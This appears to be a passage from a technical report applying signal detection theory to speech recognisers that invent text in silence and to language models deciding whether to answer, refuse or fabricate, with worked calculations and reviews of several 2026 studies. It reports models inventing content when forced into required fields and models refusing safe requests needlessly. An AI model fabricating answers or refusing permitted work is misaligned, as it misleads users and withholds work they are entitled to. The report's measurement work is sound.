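Here Nₛ and Nₙ are the numbers of signal and noise trials, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the given point. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. For the example above, the interval for d' runs from 1.49 to 2.09. Since c is minus half the sum of the two z-values, its variance is a quarter of that of d', and its interval runs from −0.52 to −0.23. This interval lies entirely below zero, so the recogniser's readiness to respond is well established, though its sensitivity is uncertain by 0.3 in either direction.

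Small tests give much less precise estimates. Gupta and Tanwisuth used only 28 to 30 requests for three of the most advanced models in their study, because of the cost. If half of 30 requests were unsafe and the true d' were 2, the interval would extend about 1.1 on either side (author's calculation).

The approximation is poor when d' is high and trials are few. Suero and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated experiments in each of 72 conditions, with 20 to 80 trials of each kind. At a d' of 3, with 30 trials of each kind and an off-centre criterion, the approximation overstated the variance by about 140 per cent. An exact method by the psychologist Jeff Miller was never wrong by more than about 18 per cent. It computes z for every possible number of hits and weights each value by the binomial probability of that number at the observed hit rate. The variance of these weighted values is the variance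 of z(H). The same calculation for false alarms gives the variance of z(FA), and the sum of the two is the variance of d'.

A third option is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of trials at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used 10,000 such draws for each condition in a study of three language models.

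The bootstrap suits comparisons between recognisers because the tester can score both on the same randomly drawn clips each time. Under the formula, if two recognisers were each tested on their own 400 clips, as in the example, their d' values would need to differ by about 0.42 to exceed the gap that chance would usually produce. With the bootstrap, the tester can also draw whole recordings instead of clips. This matters if dozens of clips come from one room with one noisy fan, because they amount to far fewer than dozens of independent trials.

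### Several thresholds and the ROC curve

One pair of rates shows how a system behaves at one threshold. To see how it would behave at others, the tester plots an ROC curve, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where nothing passes the threshold, to the top right, where everything does. A system with no sensitivity follows the straight diagonal between these corners. The more sensitive the system, the closer its curve comes to the top left corner, where it would catch every signal without a false alarm.

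If the system produces a score for each clip, the tester needs only one run and can apply as many thresholds as needed to the saved scores. Psychologists do much the same with people by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no. A four-point scale gives three points on the curve, because the experimenter can count only the highest rating as a yes, or the highest two, or the highest three.

For Whisper, the no-speech probability can serve as the score, with low values as evidence of speech. By default, though, Whisper also keeps any text that the decoder produced with enough confidence, whatever the no-speech probability. A confident "thank you" would therefore be kept even with the no-speech threshold at zero, and the curve would stop short of the bottom left corner. To trace the rest of it, the tester would have to drop the confidence condition or vary it as well.

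A system without a usable score needs a separate run for each setting. Gupta and Tanwisuth got one point for each of eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. They then drew the equal-variance curve for each model:

H = Φ(z(FA) + d')

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. With separate runs, new instructions may change sensitivity as well as the criterion, and the points would then belong to different curves. Changing the threshold on a saved score cannot change sensitivity, because the clips stay in the same order.

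The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the whole curve in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen signal trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen noise trial, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With saved scores, the tester can compute it directly by comparing every speech clip with every clip without speech. If both distributions of evidence are normal and equally wide, then

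AUC = Φ(d' / √2)

which gives 0.90 for the recogniser with a d' of 1.79. Some programs instead join the measured points with straight lines and add up the area beneath. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this generally gives too low a figure, because the true curve bulges above the lines.

### When the two curves differ in width

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence varies as much on signal trials as on noise trials. To test this, the tester plots z(H) against z(FA), which turns the ROC curve into a z-ROC. If the evidence is normal, the z-ROC is a straight line. Suppose the noise curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the signal curve has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the threshold is at t. Then z(FA) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t)/σ. Substituting one into the other gives

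z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(FA)

The slope, s, is therefore 1/σ, the width of the noise curve divided by the width of the signal curve. A slope of 1 means the two curves have equal variance, and a slope below 1 means the evidence varies more when a signal is present.

With unequal widths, d' changes as the threshold moves, even though the two curves stay the same. For example, with μ = 1.5 and σ = 1.5, a strict threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gives a hit rate of 46 per cent and a d' of 1.55. A lax threshold with a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent gives a hit rate of 84 per cent and a d' of 1.00 (author's calculation). Comparing the two settings by d' would wrongly suggest that the strict threshold made the system better at distinguishing signal from noise.

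The remedy is d_a, which divides the distance between the centres by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, a kind of average width:

d_a = μ / √((1 + σ²) / 2) = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

In the example, d_a is 1.18 at both thresholds. When s = 1, d_a equals d'. Under the normal model, AUC = Φ(d_a / √2), regardless of the widths of the two distributions.

Unequal variance is common in human detection data. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, reanalysed 11 data sets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. On average, the signal curve was about one and a half times as wide as the noise curve. The mean d' was 1.85, while the mean d_a was 1.43 from confidence ratings and 1.36 from response times, so d' overstated sensitivity by 29 and 36 per cent respectively. The overstatement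 was larger for people with stricter criteria.

The widest signal curves tended to come from two experiments that mixed easy and hard targets. Pooling speech at several signal-to-noise ratios in a test of recognisers may widen the signal curve in the same way, because clear speech produces stronger evidence than nearly inaudible speech. Computing d' or d_a separately for each ratio avoids some of this widening and shows where the recogniser starts to fail.

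Cacioli found unequal variance in language models too. Three models answered trivia and other factual questions. Correct answers counted as signal trials and wrong answers as noise trials, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. This experiment tested whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so the result may not apply to speech and silence.

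The study also shows how fragile d_a can be. In one condition, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a d_a of 1.86 (interval 1.51 to 4.55) and an AUC of 0.62 (interval 0.61 to 0.63). If the evidence were normally distributed, a d_a of 1.86 would imply an AUC of about 0.91 (author's calculation), far above the measured value. Cacioli had sorted the scores into 20 bins of equal width. In some conditions most bins held few answers, which made d_a unstable, and Cacioli regards AUC as the more robust measure. However, the AUC may be too low because Cacioli computed it with straight lines between the points. When d_a and AUC disagree this much, the tester should look at the distributions themselves before reporting either.

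### A threshold sweep of Whisper-medium

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala published enough data to try the procedure on a real recogniser. They ran the unmodified medium-sized Whisper model with four thresholds on the no-speech probability, as a baseline for their method of editing the model's internal activity. Raising the threshold lets more text through, which makes the criterion more liberal. The noise trials were environmental sounds from ESC-50, UrbanSound8K and FSD50K, and the signal trials were audiobook readings from LibriSpeech. The first three columns below are theirs, with the second and third in per cent. The rest were calculated for this report, assuming normal curves of equal width.

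| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.08 | 0.80 | 2.41 | −1.12 | 3.53 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 20.42 | 0.35 | 2.70 | −0.83 | 3.52 | −0.94 |
| 0.6 | 29.49 | 0.14 | 2.99 | −0.54 | 3.53 | −1.22 |
| 0.7 | 42.75 | 0.09 | 3.12 | −0.18 | 3.30 | −1.47 |

The first three rows show the pattern of a pure criterion shift. Between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the false-alarm rate more than doubles and the miss rate falls by more than four-fifths, but z(H) and z(FA) both rise by 0.58. Their difference, d′, therefore stays the same, and only c changes. On the z-ROC, the three points lie on a line with a slope of 0.99.

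Changing the threshold cannot make Whisper better or worse at separating speech from noise, because it acts on a score that Whisper has already produced. The constant d' therefore suggests only that the equal-variance model fits well in this range. If d' had drifted, the cause would have been that model's assumptions or the sample.

The last row does drift, but its miss rate of 0.09 per cent amounts to only about five of the 5,559 utterances in the two LibriSpeech test sets. With two misses instead of five, d' would have been 3.56. The approximate 95 per cent interval for d' in this row runs from 3.0 to 3.6. Including the row lowers the fitted slope from 0.99 to 0.77, so whether Whisper-medium appears to have equal variance depends on about five audiobook clips.

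If d' is about 3.53 and the equal-variance model holds, a stricter threshold that put c at 0 would give false-alarm and miss rates of about 3.9 per cent each. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent would raise misses to about 11 per cent. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did not test thresholds this strict, but these predictions suggest that Whisper-medium's false-alarm rate of nearly 30 per cent at the default threshold of 0.6 comes mainly from a liberal criterion, at least when the speech is this clear.

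The choice of speech is the biggest limit on these figures. The LibriSpeech readings are clear and not matched to the noise clips. A patient murmuring across a consulting room would produce weaker evidence, so d' would probably be much lower. The slope may not stay near 1 either.

The false-alarm rates are averages over three quite different collections. At the default threshold, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report rates for the medium model of 14.52 per cent on UrbanSound8K, 26.50 per cent on ESC-50 and 41.95 per cent on FSD50K. Combined with the same miss rate of 0.14 per cent, these give d' values of 4.05, 3.62 and 3.19. d' therefore varies much more between collections than between thresholds, which the single figure of 3.53 does not show. The mean of the three rates is 27.66 per cent, not the 29.49 per cent in the sweep, and the paper does not explain the difference. Using the lower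 figure would raise d' by about 0.05.

Word error rate barely changes with the threshold. Over the whole sweep, the average word error rate on speech stayed between 5.46 and 5.77 per cent, while the false-alarm rate more than tripled.

In a second sweep in the same paper, the speech was too easy for the model. The sweep's rates at the default threshold match those of large-v3. The no-speech rule rejected two of the 5,559 utterances at a threshold of 0.5, one each at 0.6 and 0.7, and none at 0.8 or 0.9. With the log-linear correction, d' varies between 3.15 and 3.53. The apparent loss of sensitivity at the highest thresholds is a ceiling artefact, because false alarms keep rising while the hit rate is already at or near 100%.

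The results of this sweep are also inconsistent. Making a rule more permissive while everything else stays the same cannot lower either rate, but the rate on FSD50K falls from 21.43 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 to 21.35 per cent at 0.6, then rises to 40.16 per cent at 0.7. The drop is small, but it means that the outputs changed between runs or that one of the figures is wrong.

### Hits and false alarms must count the same response

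The formulas give a result for any two percentages, but it can be badly misleading if the two do not count the same kind of response. Suppose a tester takes Zolkepli's results for large-v3 and pairs the 61.9 per cent of room-tone clips for which the model wrote words with the 68.5 per cent of phrases that it recovered amid room tone. The second figure leaves out garbled phrases, which are hits in a detection test. The resulting d' of about 0.2, which would mean that the model barely distinguishes speech from room tone, could therefore be far too low. If the model wrote some words for 99 per cent of the phrases (an invented figure), d' would be about 2.0.

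Some applications need one measure of both whether the recogniser detected speech and whether it got the words right. Similarly, in radiology, a reader may correctly report a tumour but point to the wrong spot. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, a study of how observers find lesions in noisy images, distinguishes ordinary ROC analysis from localisation ROC analysis, which counts a true positive only when the location is also correct.

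Someone testing a recogniser could likewise plot the share of speech clips with an acceptable transcript against the false-alarm rate. The curve is useful, but d' does not apply to it. A recogniser that responds to everything has a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent, but its share of acceptable transcripts is limited by its accuracy. The curve therefore ends below the top right corner, which an ordinary ROC curve always reaches. It is usually simpler to report the word error rate separately, for the clips on which the recogniser responded.

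### Long recordings

Everything so far assumes separate clips. A consultation or a police interview is one long recording in which speech comes and goes, so the false-alarm rate has no natural denominator, because we can't count the times the recogniser could have invented text but didn't.

Cutting the recording into windows gives a count of noise trials, but the false-alarm rate and d' then depend on the window length. Suppose an hour-long recording has 40 minutes without speech, and the recogniser detects 95 per cent of the utterances and inserts 12 invented sentences. With 30-second windows there are 80 noise trials, the false-alarm rate is 15 per cent and d' is 2.68. With five-second windows the same transcript gives 480 noise trials, a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent and a d' of 3.60. (These are the author's calculations, which assume that each invention falls in its own window and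 that the hit rate is unchanged.)

Psychologists encountered this problem when they asked listeners to press a key whenever they heard a faint tone during two minutes of noise, without telling them how many tones there would be or when. Medical imaging has the same problem because a scan can contain any number of lesions. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks-Based Automatic Breast Segmentation and Mass Detection in DCE-MRI*, which describes a program for detecting breast tumours, calls true negatives (correct rejections) meaningless in this kind of task.

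Free-response ROC analysis keeps the share of targets found on the vertical axis but replaces the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis with the average number of false marks per case. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of what readers notice outside the colon on low-dose CT scans, points out that the horizontal axis has no upper limit, because a reader can make any number of false marks on one scan.

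To apply the method to transcription, a person first labels when somebody is speaking in each recording. An utterance counts as found if the recogniser wrote words at that time. An unbroken run of words in a stretch without speech counts as one false mark, so a loop of fifty "thank you"s counts once. The tester then repeats the count at several thresholds and plots the share of utterances found against the number of false marks per hour of audio without speech. In the example above, the recogniser would find 95 per cent of utterances and make 18 false marks per hour of audio without speech, whatever the window.

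The tester still has to decide how closely the words must match an utterance in time. Imaging researchers make a similar decision about location. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, which tested automatic detection of brain lesions, accepted a detection only if its centre lay inside the area that experts had marked, a stricter rule than in many other studies. Whisper's timestamps can be off, so a very strict rule might count some correct transcripts as both a miss and a false mark. Reporting results for a strict rule and a loose one would show how much the choice affects them.

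The area under a free-response curve has no fixed maximum because the horizontal axis has no upper limit. *The potential of federated learning for self-configuring medical object detection* describes a common substitute, the average share of targets found at several chosen rates of false positives per image. For transcripts, the chosen rates might be one, five and 20 inventions per hour.

Another version, alternative free-response analysis, ignores all false marks in each case except the highest-scoring one. The horizontal axis then shows the share of cases with at least one false mark above the threshold. It ends at 1, so the area under the curve can again serve as a summary. For people without epilepsy, the epilepsy study computed both the mean number of false detections per person and the share of people with at least one.

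For transcripts, the share measures how often a recording without speech produces invented text. It counts a transcript with one invented sentence the same as one with twenty, and it rises with the length of the recording. If inventions occurred independently at 18 per hour, about 26 per cent of one-minute recordings and 95 per cent of ten-minute recordings would produce at least one (author's calculation). Two recognisers are therefore comparable on this measure only if their recordings are equally long.

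## What changes a model's readiness to respond

Whisper's users can move its criterion without affecting its sensitivity by changing the threshold on the no-speech probability. Most language models offer no such threshold, so people make them answer more or less readily by changing the instructions, the answer format, the sampling temperature or what they tell the model about the odds. Any of these changes can alter the evidence as well as the criterion. Detection theory assumes that sensitivity stays fixed while the criterion moves, and this assumption holds much better for some of these settings than for others.

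### Forms with no way to decline

Software often asks language models for JSON rather than prose. JSON consists of named fields that another program can read. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested whether the fields themselves lead models to invent content. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted to 40 social media posts. The models received the posts with counts of likes and replies, but no text from any reply. Each model answered the same question about the same posts in three formats: a few sentences of prose; a JSON form in which every field allowed either "insufficient evidence" or an empty value; and a JSON form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

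The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model invented a reaction. Each cell covers 40 trials, except that Opus had 53 in each JSON format. The models in the first nine rows are open, meaning anyone can download them.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
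| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It invented a reaction in 1 of 40 prose answers and every time in the form with required fields. The posts were identical, so the model had the same evidence about the missing replies in both formats. JSON itself doesn't seem to confuse the model, since it invented nothing when the form had an escape. A language model scored the prose answers and a simple program scored the forms, which might explain some of the gap between them. But the same program scored both kinds of form, and the rate still went from 0 to 100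 per cent. This points to a change in the criterion, the model's readiness to respond.

Usman's other test shows why "criterion" is not quite the right word for the form with required fields. The test used 20 customer support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts. In one version, the body of the ticket said only that nobody had transcribed the call, and in the control version it contained the transcript. With the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in the required fields correctly for all 20 tickets. Without it, the Claude models declined every time, while GPT-5.5 filled in all 20 forms. With the log-linear correction, d' is 3.96 for each Claude model and 0 for GPT-5.5 (author's calculation).

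GPT-5.5 seems able to tell a transcribed call from an untranscribed one, although a d' of 0 would normally mean that it cannot. It invented nothing for the same untranscribed tickets when it responded in prose or in the form with an escape. In the forms with required fields, it picked a sentiment such as "frustrated" from the list all 20 times, but in the free-text field for a customer quote it wrote that no quote was available.

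The zero results from the form, because a system that must respond on every trial has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent, however well it detects signals. An observer with a very liberal criterion still rejects the weakest evidence, but a system that cannot decline has no criterion to set, and neither d' nor c describes it. Usman's remedy is to add an escape value, which lets the system decline, to every required list.

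In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut invention in prose from 39 to 4 per cent. When the output had required fields, the instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three of the open models, but Phi-4's rate of invention fell from 100 per cent to zero because it left the fields empty. This comparison had only ten trials per model.

A model can still ignore a form that is described only in the prompt. Haiku did this for all 40 posts and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus ignored the form in 39 of 53 trials. A customer's software would probably register these replies as a crash. Sonnet ignored the form for every untranscribed ticket but invented reactions to 90 per cent of the posts. A model's readiness to respond in one subject is therefore a poor guide to its readiness in another.

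Constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the form, removes that option. When Usman tried it with five open models, all five invented a reaction every time, even though "insufficient evidence" was a permitted answer. They never chose "insufficient evidence" for the sentiment, themes or quote, but chose it 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was. Usman infers that the models detect this choice but don't select it where it would replace a substantive answer.

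That may be too generous, because eight of the nine open models also invented reactions in more than 80 per cent of their prose answers, where declining was easy. They may be bad at detecting that the replies are missing. We can't tell poor sensitivity from a liberal criterion because the table has no hit rates for posts with real replies.

### Instructions, stated odds and rewards

Prose instructions leave a model free to decline, so they better test whether the criterion can move on its own. Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of refusals used eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, and each written at three levels of detail. The study differs from tests with null inputs because every request has content, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily, not that it invents more.

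The prompts mainly changed the criterion (c) and had less effect on sensitivity (d'). Gupta and Tanwisuth measure the effect with partial η², the share of variation a factor explains after the variation explained by other factors is removed. Whether the prompt favored refusing or answering had a partial η² of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d'. Average c was 0.302 with prompts that favored refusing and 0.553 with prompts that favored answering, and all 13 models showed an increase. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

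These shifts are modest. At a d' of 2.4, switching from an "answer" prompt to a "refuse" prompt would raise the refusal rate from about 74 to 82 per cent for unsafe requests and from about 4 to 7 per cent for safe ones (author's calculation). The automated labels were also imperfect. A person who checked 105 responses from the three most advanced models agreed with the automated label on 72.

In Cacioli's trivia experiments, a prompt that urged caution led one model to refuse about 11 per cent of questions and another about 8 per cent. The prompt moved the criterion, c, by at most 0.11, but lowered sensitivity, d_a, by 0.11 to 0.25. Cacioli suspects that it disrupted the models' processing instead of simply making them more careful.

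Telling human observers how common signals are is a classic way to move their criterion (c). Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this with six open models that judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The prompt stated that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts were AI-written. Raising the figure from 20 to 80 moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both figures, so c could not move. d' changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Among the 14 comparisons where answers varied enough under every condition, c shifted reliably in all of them and d' in three.

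Laubrock also compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. By Bayes' rule, raising the prior probability of "AI" from 20 to 80 per cent should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text, because the prior odds go from 1:4 to 4:1. Before post-training, it multiplied them by only 1.2 to 4 across the six models. Afterwards, the effect was too large in five of the six, with factors from about 39 to about 56,000 (converted from Laubrock's logarithms for this report). Some of this increase reflects a change of scale, because post-training also made the models' odds respond more strongly to the texts themselves.

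Every text in the study had an author, so the study did not test null inputs. Still, if a developer tells an assistant that most recordings contain speech, its criterion could shift much further than the stated proportion justifies.

Rewards are the other classic method, and models seem to respond to them erratically. Suppose a correct answer earns R points, a wrong one costs W and declining earns A. Answering is worthwhile if the probability p of being right satisfies

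p > (A + W) / (R + W)

*I-CALM* (2026) announced such payoffs to GPT-5 mini before asking it factual questions. With R = 1, W = 1 and A = 0.4, the model should answer only if it is at least 70 per cent sure, and 41.8 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty W to 100 points should have pushed the threshold to 99.4 per cent, but the share of wrong answers hardly moved, at 42.5 per cent. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points lowered it to 28.5 per cent, although at that price the model should never have answered at all. (The thresholds are the author's calculations.)

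Earlier turns in a conversation can affect a model's readiness to respond as much as explicit instructions do. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models neutral evidence after an earlier turn had stated an answer. When that turn came from the assistant and sounded confident, Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 percentage points less often. When a user insisted on the answer, gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, abstained 41.3 points more often. But the user's message asked for confirmation, and the scoring counted a failure to confirm as an abstention, so pressure may explain little of the increase.

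### Why temperature is not a pure criterion setting

Temperature looks as if it should act on the criterion alone. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, x, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 98 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 88 per cent at 1 and 73 per cent at 2. For any one token, temperature does not change the raw scores, only the probabilities computed from them.

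Cacioli therefore predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that temperature would change c but not the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Two instruction-tuned models and one base model, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. Every question had an answer, so none of the inputs were null. Signal trials were those the model answered correctly.

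The prediction failed because AUC changed along with the criterion, c. From the lowest temperature to the highest, c rose from about −2.88 to about −1.40, and AUC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146, depending on the model and question set. The plan allowed for a change in AUC of at most 0.016. The models also got more questions wrong. The base version of Llama 3 fell from 59.2 to 33.6 per cent correct on one question set.

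AUC can rise while accuracy falls because a higher temperature changes the model's answers, and in Cacioli's test those answers determine whether each trial counts as signal or noise. In a hearing test, by contrast, the recording stays the same however cautious the listener is. Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of scores, not to better knowledge.

A change in the mix of wrong answers could have much the same effect. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the base model's error rate rose from about 41 to 66 per cent, and its AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857. Suppose the additional wrong answers were improbable strings that scored below every correct answer, and the other scores kept their old order. The AUC at the highest temperature would then be (40.8 × 0.751 + 25.6 × 1) / 66.4 = 0.85, close to the measured value. This is the author's own calculation and an extreme case,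 but it shows that AUC can rise by this much just because the model makes more obvious mistakes.

The criterion c was most liberal at the lowest temperature, although Cacioli likens low temperatures to conservative responding. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, so more answers probably pass a fixed cut-off.

At a temperature of 1.0, the z-ROC slopes on the two question sets were 0.63 and 0.58 for the instruction-tuned Llama, 0.57 and 0.54 for Mistral, and 0.78 and 0.84 for the base Llama. All are below 1, so scores varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones, especially in the instruction-tuned models. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the slope on the first question set rose from 0.52 at the lowest temperature to 0.65 at the highest.

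A follow-up with a fourth model suggests that temperature doesn't affect sensitivity (d') in a consistent direction. In Cacioli (2026), *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, d' rose with temperature for Mistral but fell for Gemma 2.

Null inputs would allow a cleaner test of temperature, because an empty recording is a noise trial whatever the system outputs. A higher temperature could change the response but not the trial's label.

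### Moving the threshold inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the threshold in the model's internal scores instead of inferring it from the answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the same rates on the required form, but Qwen3-0.6B was free to say no.

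Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes". The difference was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.887). But nearly all the differences were positive, so the model almost always answered "yes". The average difference was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change, and moving that point raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In detection theory, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d' of 1.71. A threshold midway between the two distributions would then give about 80 per cent correct (author's calculation), close to the 81 per cent observed.

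Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They brought the average difference back to the switching point and raised accuracy to 82 per cent, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same. Examples are thus another everyday setting that can mainly shift the criterion. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy fell as the distance from the switching point grew (rank correlation −0.93). All these results come from logic problems with complete premises, not from tests with missing inputs.

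Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied the decision to act, with 1,880 questions about physical situations. For example, a room is very dry, and the model must say whether using a humidifier would be wise. A rule calculates the evidence for acting:

E = |v| − |v + m|

Here v is the room's distance from normal and m is the tool's effect. A very dry room has v = −2, so a humidifier with m = 2 gives E = 2. An industrial dehumidifier with m = −3 dries the room further and gives E = −3. Dong and colleagues plotted how often each model answered yes at each value of E. The steepness of the fitted curve measures sensitivity, and the value of E where the curve crosses 50 per cent measures the criterion.

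In a study of 44 open models, 21 had a criterion that could be determined well when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Of these, 18 were conservative, saying yes less often than the rule justified. In four models, most of this conservatism came from a preference for the word "no". When the question asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, the same preference made them readier to use it, because "no" now favoured using the tool. A tester who asks a model "Is there any speech in this recording?" should therefore try the opposite wording too.

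Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, then training an unmodified copy to reproduce the altered answers. In Qwen3-8B, this moved the crossing point from 2.33 to −2.11. None of the four models they trained showed a significant change in sensitivity, although they could rule out a change larger than 0.12 in only two of them. On six other benchmarks, all 23 model-benchmark pairs they scored shifted toward acting.

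Training on the correct answers, by contrast, changed both sensitivity and criterion. It made the curves much steeper, raised accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points and brought the crossing point close to zero.

The main test always describes its situations fully, so it contains no null inputs. One of the six benchmarks comes closer to having them, because its list of tools leaves out the function the model needs.

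### Is a language model an observer?

Detection theory assumes a single scale of evidence. A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it generates a token, and its decision to respond may not depend on a single quantity. If it doesn't, the criterion c may not describe any setting in the model that an engineer could adjust.

Laubrock's results support this objection. With its usual chat prompt, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.30 on newspaper articles, so it tended to judge human texts more AI-like than AI texts. A bias toward one answer shifts all texts alike and can't reverse their order, so adjusting a threshold, which worked well for Villuri and colleagues, would not help here. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the same articles well, with a median d' of 2.66, so the models contained the relevant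 information but used it the wrong way round.

The score can also combine different kinds of evidence. Cacioli found that the models often assigned lower probabilities to correct answers than to their own wrong answers, which were more fluent. An answer can therefore score high because it is true or only because it resembles what the model would write. Invented output is usually fluent, so it may score high for the second reason.

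Cacioli replies that detection theory is used here to measure performance, with no claim about how a model works. Researchers use it the same way for medical diagnosis and eyewitness identification. Cacioli's follow-up makes a comparison with animal experiments, which can show that an animal's behavior depends on how uncertain it is without showing that the animal reflects on its own mind.

The reply is right about measurement. A system's hit rate and its false-alarm rate on null inputs can be measured whatever goes on inside it, and d' and c summarise them. But the reply doesn't justify using results under one prompt to predict how the system will behave under another. That prediction requires sensitivity to stay fixed, and in the experiments above it often shifts a little and sometimes a lot.

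Even in this limited use, the theory can correct a plausible diagnosis. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on answerable and unanswerable questions, including some that were missing a necessary document. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its scores for the likeliest opening of an answer and the likeliest opening of a refusal, such as "I don't know". The difference between the scores separated the two kinds of question with an average AUC of 0.811, but it favored answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge, which makes it sound like a liberal criterion.

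If the curves are normal and equally wide, an AUC of 0.811 corresponds to a d' of about 1.25. With a false-alarm rate of 27 per cent, this implies a hit rate of about 74 per cent and a c of almost exactly 0 (author's calculation). These averages suggest that the threshold was already near the midpoint, so making the models more cautious would mostly have exchanged invented answers for needless refusals.

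Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate activations of the parts of the network that contribute to the difference. The classifier was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the difference itself and cut needless refusals by a factor of 2.5. Combining the parts into a single score had lost some useful evidence about whether the network could answer.

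## Judging fixes for speech recognisers

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop Whisper from inventing text, and almost all of them lower its false-alarm rate. A program that always returns an empty transcript does that too, so a fix also has to be judged by how well Whisper still transcribes speech.

### A rule for comparing two versions

If a fix gives a recogniser fewer false alarms and fewer misses on the same clips, with the same definition of a response, the new version is better at telling speech from its absence, at least at that setting. This holds whatever the shape of the evidence curves. Changing the old version's threshold could not have lowered both errors, because a stricter threshold can only remove responses and a laxer one can only add them.

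A fix usually lowers one error rate and raises the other. The clearest comparison is then to tighten the old version's threshold until its false-alarm rate matches the new version's, and see which version misses less speech. Without such a test, d' is a reasonable substitute if the score distributions for speech and non-speech are roughly normal and equally wide.

A fix should at least do better than discarding transcripts at random. Randomly discarding half of them halves both the false alarms and the hits, so a fix that cuts false alarms from 40 to 20 per cent and hits from 90 to 45 per cent is no better. The same comparison works for measures to which d' does not apply, such as the share of phrases transcribed correctly.

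Many papers give a word error rate for speech but no miss rate. The word error rate still limits how much speech the recogniser can have dropped, because every word in a dropped clip counts as an error. If the word error rate is 3 per cent, the dropped clips cannot contain more than 3 per cent of the words.

### Stricter settings

A stricter no-speech threshold changes only the criterion, as the sweep of Whisper-medium showed, and it may reduce false alarms only slightly. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tightened the threshold for large-v3 from 0.6 to 0.5, the average false-alarm rate fell from 47.2 to 46.0 per cent.

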